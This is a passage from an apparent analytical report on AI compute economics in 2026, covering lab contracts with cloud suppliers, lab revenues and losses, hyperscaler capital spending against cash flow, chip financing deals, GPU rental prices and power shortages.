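A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it hasn't yet delivered. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion on September 30, 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment equals about 19% of it. Because the same contract is an obligation for Anthropic and part of Amazon's backlog, adding labs' commitments to suppliers' backlogs counts it twice.

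Longer supply chains can cause the same chips to be counted a third time. When Microsoft rents chips from a smaller company to serve Anthropic, the smaller company may record Microsoft's order in its backlog while Microsoft records Anthropic's. All three totals then rise, even though only one set of chips goes into a data center.

The duplicates are hard to remove because the companies rarely name each other. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. For example, Akamai has disclosed about $11.6 billion of business from Anthropic, but the prospectus doesn't name Akamai. Amounts reported in the press can also differ from the binding minimum. Zinner had earlier cited a report of a $200 billion Google deal over five years, whereas the October filing gave a minimum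 of $114.5 billion over more than seven years. The two figures may cover different agreements.

Some suppliers are also tiny compared with what they have agreed to build. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the labs' largest commitments equal 9.9 times annual revenue at Oracle, 2,057 times at the energy company SB Energy and 3,133 times at Nscale. Oracle would have to grow very quickly to deliver, but the other two have barely begun to operate at this scale. Their contracts are much stronger evidence that the labs want compute than that the labs will get it on time.

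### Announced and delivered

Earlier announcements give some idea of how much to discount such plans. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center program over four years, and said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's capacity from all suppliers grew by 1.3 GW during 2025, which would cost roughly $40 billion at the cost per gigawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The announcement set no date for finishing the first $100 billion, but anyone who expected all of it to become working chips within a year would have expected more than twice as much new capacity as OpenAI got.

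Project Rainier, Amazon's program for Anthropic, came closer to its target. In October 2025, Amazon said the project had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running and that Anthropic would be using more than a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the main campus had about 700,000 by then. But the target also included chips elsewhere, and Amazon had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total, so Amazon may well have met it.

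Musk's plans for Colossus 2 took longer. In July 2025 he announced a first batch of 550,000 Blackwell chips, the earliest of which would start running within weeks. About 110,000 were running at the end of the year. By mid-2026, a year after the announcement, the site had around 1.1 million H100e, equal to some 440,000 of these chips, or four-fifths of the batch. Musk aims to have over a million GPUs running there by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). To reach that, the site would have to more than double in half a year.

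Three projects are too few to reliably estimate how much to discount announced capacity, and all three belong to companies that could raise enormous sums. Most of the capacity did arrive, often months later than the announcements suggested. Such delays spread additions over a longer period, so growth looks slower at first and steadier afterward. SpaceX delivered fastest, supplying the capacity in its original deal with Anthropic in about two months, because many of the chips were already running.

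### When a lab can't pay

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, only 15% of what it owes its suppliers in the 12 months from October. The company has been offering large customers lower prices in exchange for multiyear contracts with fixed minimums.

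If demand fell, the take-or-pay contracts would keep Anthropic's spending up for a while, even as its chips sat idle. Chip counts and cloud revenue could therefore both look healthy in the first year of a bust. Anthropic would cut where it could do so cheaply, starting with the SpaceX agreements, undelivered Microsoft capacity and chips it had not yet ordered for its leased buildings. New chip orders could fall long before the contracts expired.

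A large enough fall would break the firm contracts too. Zinner points out that they give suppliers a right to payment but no guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. If a customer can't pay in full, a supplier may accept lower payments over a longer period rather than lose the customer. In a US bankruptcy, a company can usually reject contracts that neither side has finished carrying out, and the suppliers then become creditors for their losses. Some suppliers would also lose money on Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that seven of them agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares.

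If a lab failed, Amazon or Google could still use the chips for their own products or rent them to someone else, though at a lower price if several labs were in trouble at once. A power plant built for a single campus would be harder to reuse. Smaller suppliers such as Nscale could fail before they finished building, and the chips they had planned to buy would never be added to the world's stock.

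## Revenue, capital spending and debt

Cloud companies buy chips and buildings, then recover the cost over several years from customers such as the labs, which pay with sales revenue or investors' money. Chip purchases could therefore stop growing if the labs' sales fall short of expectations, or if the cloud companies can't raise enough money to operate until they recover their costs.

### How fast the labs' sales have grown

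Young companies usually report annualized revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers who switch between them don't affect the total.

| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
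| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5 times, in about eight months |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue rarely double it in a year. One explanation for the faster growth in 2026 is that coding agents became good enough for much wider use in late 2025. If so, the faster growth may not last. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but only tripled in 2024. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026 but took about four months to double again, which You and Bye saw as a possible sign of slowing.

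Anthropic's share of the August total was about $65 billion, and its accounts support that figure. Rijo reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, which annualize to $46 billion and $68 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

OpenAI's revenue figures need more care. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. According to Axios, the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of these sales.

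Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI use through a cloud platform that keeps $20. Under gross counting, the lab records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. Under net counting, it records $80 of revenue. The lab keeps $80 either way, so the choice changes its reported revenue but not its profit. If Axios is right, OpenAI's correction reflected a change in how revenue was counted, not a loss of business, and the two labs' sales to final customers were closer to each other than their published revenues were. The correction doesn't affect the August total, because You and Bye had put OpenAI at just over $40 billion.

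The stall that followed is more worrying. OpenAI ended November still at about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The article attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model and describes strong competition from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

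Two flat months are too few to establish a plateau. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $21 billion at the start of the year and had grown about 2.4-fold by November. This is close to the 2.2-fold growth it was reportedly budgeting for 2026, which Epoch AI cited earlier in the year. Even if sales stayed at the November rate, fourth-quarter revenue would rise to about $12.5 billion, because sales were lower for most of the third quarter. An increase in the next quarterly result would therefore not show that growth had resumed.

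### One lab can pay its compute bill from sales

The two labs' revenues grew at almost the same pace in the third quarter, but their losses were very different (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
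| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charitable contributions. OpenAI may make different adjustments, so the two margins are only roughly comparable, but the gap between them is far too large to come from accounting differences alone.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute and $2 billion of noncash charges for matching employees' donations. Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the cost of compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Competition may also be hurting Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports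 that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million in the quarter.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months of 2026. In 2025, by contrast, it had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, before its share sale raised another $81 billion.

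OpenAI still depends on investors. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, but its costs rose by about $4 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. If sales stay flat through December, its 2026 revenue will be roughly $35 billion, which won't cover its $50 billion compute budget for the year, let alone salaries and other costs.

Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and, according to a person familiar with its finances, has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at that rate, but tripling the compute budget again would use it up much sooner unless revenue also grew. OpenAI has also struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it reduced both the amount and its target valuation. Without new money, it could keep its current chips running for some time but would have to slow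 its expansion.

### Cloud spending overtakes cash flow

The labs' main suppliers are far richer than the labs, but their spending has grown rapidly. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Spending grew by 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, and would grow by 87% in 2026 to reach Vanguard's figure of $777 billion.

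Company results make the 2026 figure plausible. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, up from at least $640 billion in their January plans. Outside analysts raised their consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 by even more, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

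For years the hyperscalers could pay for data centers from operating cash flow, the money left from customers' payments after running costs. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to operating cash flow and cash capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using company filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Starting the trends at other dates moved the crossing by about a quarter in either direction.

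The crossing happened when expected. The table gives each company's total capital spending from Fitzgerald and from 王 (2026). 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* also reports free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus cash capex.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow | Epoch AI's projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
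| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |

The four companies' combined free cash flow is about −$26 billion. Including Oracle would probably lower the total, since Epoch AI estimated that Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow by June. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that all five companies together spent $556.9 billion on capital projects over the first nine months and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Capex had not exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

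Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta earlier than the companies' own trends implied. Some of Alphabet's shortfall was temporary, since it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up an inventory of TPUs to sell. Faster spending also widened the gap. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial site, reports that cash capex at four large cloud companies was 108% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while operating cash flow was 10.4% higher.

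Demand for the new capacity looks strong so far. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure revenue 48% and Amazon's cloud revenue 39%. Their combined revenue grew about 56%, which is fast for businesses of their size, but the capital spending meant to serve them grew faster. Some of this revenue comes from the labs, so it isn't independent evidence that final customers will pay.

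The companies have filled the gap by keeping more of their cash and raising more from outside investors. The five cut share buybacks by 83% in the first nine months of 2026, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion from new shares and $29 billion from debt. In October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US dollar bond sale since 2017. These moves don't suggest immediate distress, and Meta still held over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But growth in the companies' spending now depends much more on outside investors than it did in 2024.

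### A $34.5 billion loan for TPUs

The labs have also found ways to use chips that neither they nor the large cloud companies could easily pay for upfront. In one case, lenders committed $34.5 billion to finance more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems for Anthropic (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for one transaction), borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment securing it.

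The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different claims on the vehicle's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, Google's TPU partner, promises to cover losses on the first two tranches, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. This is vendor-supported financing, in which a supplier uses its own credit to help a customer buy its products.

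An example shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted. If the vehicle borrowed the full amount at an average of 6% and repaid it in five equal yearly payments, Anthropic's rent would have to cover about $8.2 billion a year, and about $15 billion of debt would remain after three years. If Anthropic then stopped paying and the racks sold for $5 billion, all of that would go to the A tranches. Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion or so owed on those tranches, and the B lenders would lose the last $2 billion.

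B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 lenders for taking this risk. Part of the difference compensates them for being repaid last, so the guarantee itself is worth less than 2.75 points a year to A2 lenders. Epoch AI considers the B tranche especially informative because its investors lent $4.5 billion backed only by Anthropic's rent and the racks.

Similar loans pay for the buildings. Companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers at five sites. The firm Fluidstack rents these data centers and leases them to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this backing, lenders charge 7.75% a year on the $3.2 billion of debt at one site, Lake Mariner, so they see considerable risk.

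Anthropic announced this program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and suppliers and developers arranged much of the financing before its sales grew rapidly. Epoch AI concludes from this that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence is good for the amounts borrowed so far, but Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance much more, over 20 GW through 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone for 20 GW would cost almost $700 billion.

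### Suppliers that back their own customers

Critics call such arrangements circular. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's chips, the chip maker's revenue rises by $10 billion without any outside customer paying for AI. The higher revenue can raise the chip maker's share price and make further investments easier. The suppliers' own money would then fund part of the growth in chip sales.

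The companies in this boom are closely linked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute and also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest backers.

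The objection applies much more strongly to OpenAI than to Anthropic. In the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was almost double its compute costs, and its operations generated cash over the year. Amazon and Google may have helped it grow, but customers' payments now cover its compute bill. OpenAI's revenue did not cover its costs, so investors, including its suppliers, paid the difference.

Broadcom's guarantee concentrates risk, but it doesn't inflate sales in the same way, because outside lenders provide the cash and Anthropic owes the rent. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, so Broadcom would have to pay lenders just when it was losing orders and used TPUs would sell for little. Broadcom has also sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips, which limits how many more loans it can guarantee.

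### How long the chips have to earn money

A company pays for a chip upfront but records the cost in its accounts as yearly depreciation over the chip's expected life. The hyperscalers can therefore report large profits while spending more cash than they take in. Google assumes that servers and networking equipment generally last six years, while the critics quoted by AFP estimate a chip's useful life at two or three years.

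The assumed lifetime of servers clearly affects how profitable the boom appears. In the third quarter, Google spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking, about 65% of its technical investment. A year of purchases at that pace would cost $134 billion. Spreading that cost over six years would add $22 billion a year to Google's expenses, while spreading it over three years would add $45 billion. The difference of about $22 billion is half of what Google's cloud business would earn in a year at its third-quarter operating profit of $11.1 billion, although not all the servers belong to that business.

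Depreciating the chips over fewer years wouldn't change how much cash Google had spent. Their economic life depends on how long customers will pay enough to use them. Labs keep a chip design in frontier training for roughly four years, which favors a middle estimate of that life.

Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the buildout to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and rely on its future cash to repay the loans. Such a deal fails if the asset earns less than expected or takes too long to earn it, and AI chips could do both if newer ones made them obsolete. Anthropic's five-year TPU lease partly protects its lenders, because Anthropic owes the rent even if better chips appear. But a rival with cheaper, newer chips could force Anthropic to cut its prices while its rent stays the same.

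### What a year of spending has to earn

How much revenue would justify the hyperscalers' spending in 2026? Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical 1 GW AI data center at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. To turn upfront costs into yearly ones, Epoch AI multiplies them by a capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

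Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require and *n* is the equipment's life in years. The factor for servers is 0.24, so each $1 billion of servers has to earn $240 million a year. Epoch AI uses a lower factor for buildings, which last longer, and estimates that the whole data center costs $8.5 billion a year. The total is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

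The example below makes three assumptions:

- The four largest spenders invest $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their plans.
- All of it goes into data centers like Epoch AI's, which gives about 19 GW.
- AI developers rent all the capacity at cost and need revenue of 1.57 times their compute bill to break even. That was the ratio of Anthropic's total costs to its compute costs in the third quarter, excluding the donation charges.

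| Life of computing equipment | Yearly cost of the data centers | Yearly AI revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $250 billion | About $390 billion |
| Epoch AI's main estimate | $163 billion | About $260 billion |
| Seven years | $134 billion | About $210 billion |

Estimates cited by You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year in August. The $260 billion would have to be additional, because today's revenue has to pay for chips bought earlier. AI revenue would need to more than double once the new data centers were running. At the growth rates of early 2026, this would take well under a year. If other companies' revenue also stalled, as OpenAI's has, the data centers would lose money.

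The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because some of the $730 billion pays for Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services, and the systems that choose ads at Google and Meta. It also leaves out Oracle and smaller cloud companies, and assumes that every data center is full from its first day. By this estimate, revenue would have to grow even if spending stayed flat. Spending another $730 billion in 2027 would require roughly $260 billion more in yearly revenue, and each later year would add the same amount until the first chips were retired.

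### Falling share prices and the need for outside money

Investors became much less confident in the autumn of 2026. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.5%. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centers. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). On December 4, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave 12% on news of OpenAI's stall.

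These falls are weak evidence about demand for chips. Alphabet had also reported disappointing advertising revenue and a loss on shares it owned in other companies. Nvidia's fall came a day after its chief executive testified before a Senate committee. Investors were still willing to buy Anthropic's shares, which traded 45% above their offering price in early December.

Lower share prices make the buildout more expensive. After a 12.6% fall, a company has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. This had little effect when the hyperscalers could pay for everything from operations, but it matters more to a company like Alphabet, which The Decoder reports has raised $85 billion by selling shares.

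In the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex ran at about $740 billion a year and their operating cash flow at about $720 billion. Another year of 70% growth would add about $520 billion to capex, while cash flow growth of 10% to 23% would add only $70 billion to $170 billion. The companies would then need about $370 billion to $470 billion that year from savings, loans or new shares, more than four times Alphabet's $85 billion.

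If they instead grew capex only as fast as cash flow, the gap would stay about the same size. With chips improving by 30% to 49% per dollar, they could still add about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much compute each year as the year before. Growth will therefore probably slow unless outside funding or the cash AI brings in increases greatly.

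## Rental prices, power and component supply

Company finances limit how many chips the industry can buy, while rental prices give some idea of whether it is using the chips it has. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 and its share of the server costs around 15 cents an hour, so the owner of an idle H100 gains from almost any rent above that. If many owners had idle chips, competition would push rents down toward running costs, and resale prices would fall too.

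### H100 rents since 2023

No single price series covers the whole boom. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon often listed servers with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour in mid-2023, or over $7.50 per chip. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, follows the later decline with an index from the data company Silicon Data. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the recovery in one-year contract prices through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, gives prices from Ornn, a trading platform whose index follows completed rentals.

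| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Over $7.50 | Amazon's list price |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn index |
| Early September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn index |

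Changes within one price series are more reliable than differences between series. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same week in mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Advertised prices also react slowly to demand, because providers of on-demand chips usually leave their prices unchanged for long periods. A change in demand therefore first affects how many of their chips are rented.

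Rents fell in two phases up to 2025. They fell by more than half between mid-2023 and September 2024, as new supply ended the extreme shortage, and then by 23% in nine months, a rate of about 29% a year. Compute per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, which by itself would lower the rent for a given amount of compute by 23% to 33% a year. Better chips can therefore explain the second phase without a glut. Worldwide additions of compute were growing about 2.5-fold a year at the time, so falling rents are compatible with sustained growth.

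SemiAnalysis reports that before late 2025, chip rental companies had much more unrented stock and competed on price to rent it out. Prices for one-year contracts then rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. The mid-October figure of $2.74 is also 30% above CITP's figure for December 2025.

### Sold-out capacity and usage limits

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some renters sublet parts of their clusters.

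The shortage continued into the autumn. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027" (quoted in Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Oracle reported that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use and that it was renewing expiring contracts at a 20% premium. Both companies need investors' money, so they have an interest in describing demand as strong. The renewal premium is the better evidence because customers agreed to pay it. Oracle's usage figure may include rented chips that customers leave idle.

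Compute shortages at the labs lead to limits on paying users. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's customers ran into usage caps and outages, and that the company scheduled training around peak hours, so its chips had work both during and outside those hours. When Anthropic capped usage at peak times, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, so the two labs were not equally short of compute. Anthropic's caps also partly reflect a choice to limit how much capacity it buys. Amodei has signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than risk bankrupting the company by buying too much.

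Old chips have also kept their value better than critics expected. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, with some contracts running through 2028. CoreWeave said prices for its H100-generation and older A100-generation chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter of 2026.

Much older chips have done worse. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month. They suggest that a shortage can extend a chip's working life to about six years, but they don't show that the chip would earn as much if supply were plentiful.

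Part of the demand comes from open-weight models, which anyone can run on rented hardware. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Users of open-weight models can choose the cheapest chip for the job, which is often an older one. Ornn has a stake in this question because it plans to sell futures on computing prices and protection against falls in the value of used chips, according to *Investing in Ornn*, a post by a16z crypto, one of its backers.

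### The price cuts of November 2026

Rents began to fall in November. Parekh reports that SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown in prices. SpaceX had cut the hourly rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) puts the largest cut at about 35%.

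*SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives Ornn's prices for November 23 and how far they have fallen from recent peaks. The peak prices in the table are calculated from these figures. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and the B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips.

| Chip | September 7 | Peak | November 23 | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
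| H200 | $4.56 | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | 9% |
| B300 | – | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

These falls are far too fast for better chips to explain. But they followed an even larger rise, and on November 23 the H200 still cost 43% more to rent than in early September. Prices were also moving in both directions. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the week to November 28.

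Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price in late November but 10% above the price in September. At that rate, the cluster would bring in around $180 million a month, about 6% of Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX from December. Giving up these older chips would be a small change for Anthropic.

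Accounts differ on whether the larger contract will continue past mid-2027. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives told analysts the SpaceX agreement would not. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more, as did Google. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he says prices are falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for tightly connected clusters. That would fit a market in which labs still compete for large clusters while smaller customers have more choice. But Musk is the seller, and the offer of H200s at a discount suggests that SpaceX expects lower rents in 2027, when it will also install many newer chips.

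Part of the new supply comes from a change in US policy. A new rule stops Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, which frees those chips for other customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia also imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips abroad. As a result, resale prices rose on the black market, where a B300 rack reached $2.8 million as Chinese buyers lost other routes to Nvidia's chips. Prices fell elsewhere, and thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale after the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*).

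The policy is consistent with B300 rents falling the most, but it can't explain the whole decline, because those rents had been falling since mid-October, weeks before these reports. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in late November. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups are quietly offloading capacity. This is the best evidence so far that some buyers ordered too much, but it concerns startups rather than the frontier labs. A few weeks of lower rents are also too short a period to tell whether the problem will spread.

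### How rents can stay high when chips are idle

Idle chips lower rents only if their owners offer them to others. A company that keeps spare chips in case it needs them later raises rents by reducing the supply on the market. SemiAnalysis saw this in early 2026, when customers renting chips on demand refused to give them up and labs renewed leases on old clusters instead of letting them return to the market. High rents therefore show that compute available to rent is scarce, but not that every chip is in use.

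Shortages also encourage over-ordering, as they did in earlier chip booms. A cloud company that needs 1,000 chips but expects suppliers to deliver only half of any order might order 2,000. If supply then improves and all 2,000 arrive, the company has twice what it needs and may order nothing the following year. Its supplier would have seen strong demand until the orders stopped. SemiAnalysis describes a related cycle in which companies that rent out chips buy hardware early because they expect prices to rise, which pushes prices up further.

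Short-term rents also cover only a small and unusual part of the market. The labs get most of their compute through four- or five-year contracts, often for 50 megawatts or more, and the terms are rarely public. Short-term rents reflect the capacity left over, so they can jump when a lab suddenly needs more or drop when one large cluster becomes available, while total chip use hardly changes.

### Power and construction

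Some of the missing supply is in warehouses, where Amazon was storing Nvidia GB300 racks because the data centers meant for them had enough space but too little power to turn them on. This account comes from internal Amazon documents obtained by Business Insider and summarized by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of these racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month afterward. TechSpot's *“Dark GPUs” at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) concludes that chips have become easier to buy than power.

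Amazon used to pay for equipment after it was installed. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership of racks before they reach the data center, apparently to secure them before competitors do. Amazon said it normally keeps hardware near a site until power is ready and called this good practice. The number of racks waiting at any one time is unclear.

Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion of servers has to earn $240 million a year, so Amazon loses about $60 million in earnings for each month that $3 billion of racks stays in storage. A company can accept this for a few months to keep its place in the queue, but not for years, because newer chips reduce the value of the stored ones. A power shortage therefore slows the growth of working compute first and affects chip sales later, when buyers no longer have a reason to take early delivery.

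A large data center needs a grid connection, which may require new substations and transmission lines. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis lists turbines among the products whose prices have jumped. Developers can also lose grid power they have been promised. An internal Amazon dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" tracks transmission bottlenecks, demands that Amazon reduce its power use, and contracts under which Amazon loses its allocation if a project misses a deadline.

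Construction is also short of skilled labor. Amazon is paying for housing in West Texas so that plumbers and electricians can live near a site for the two or three years until the project is complete. The chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, named skilled labor, power and permits as limits. These problems delay projects, but they haven't stopped companies from starting new ones. Cleanview Research counts 44 GW of Amazon data centers in development across 16 US states, more than three times the 13.9 GW Amazon operates, though some of the new capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers.

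In 2023, the executive in charge of Amazon's AI infrastructure promised that the company's cloud business would no longer be short of capacity by 2027. Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 as well.

### Checking construction from above

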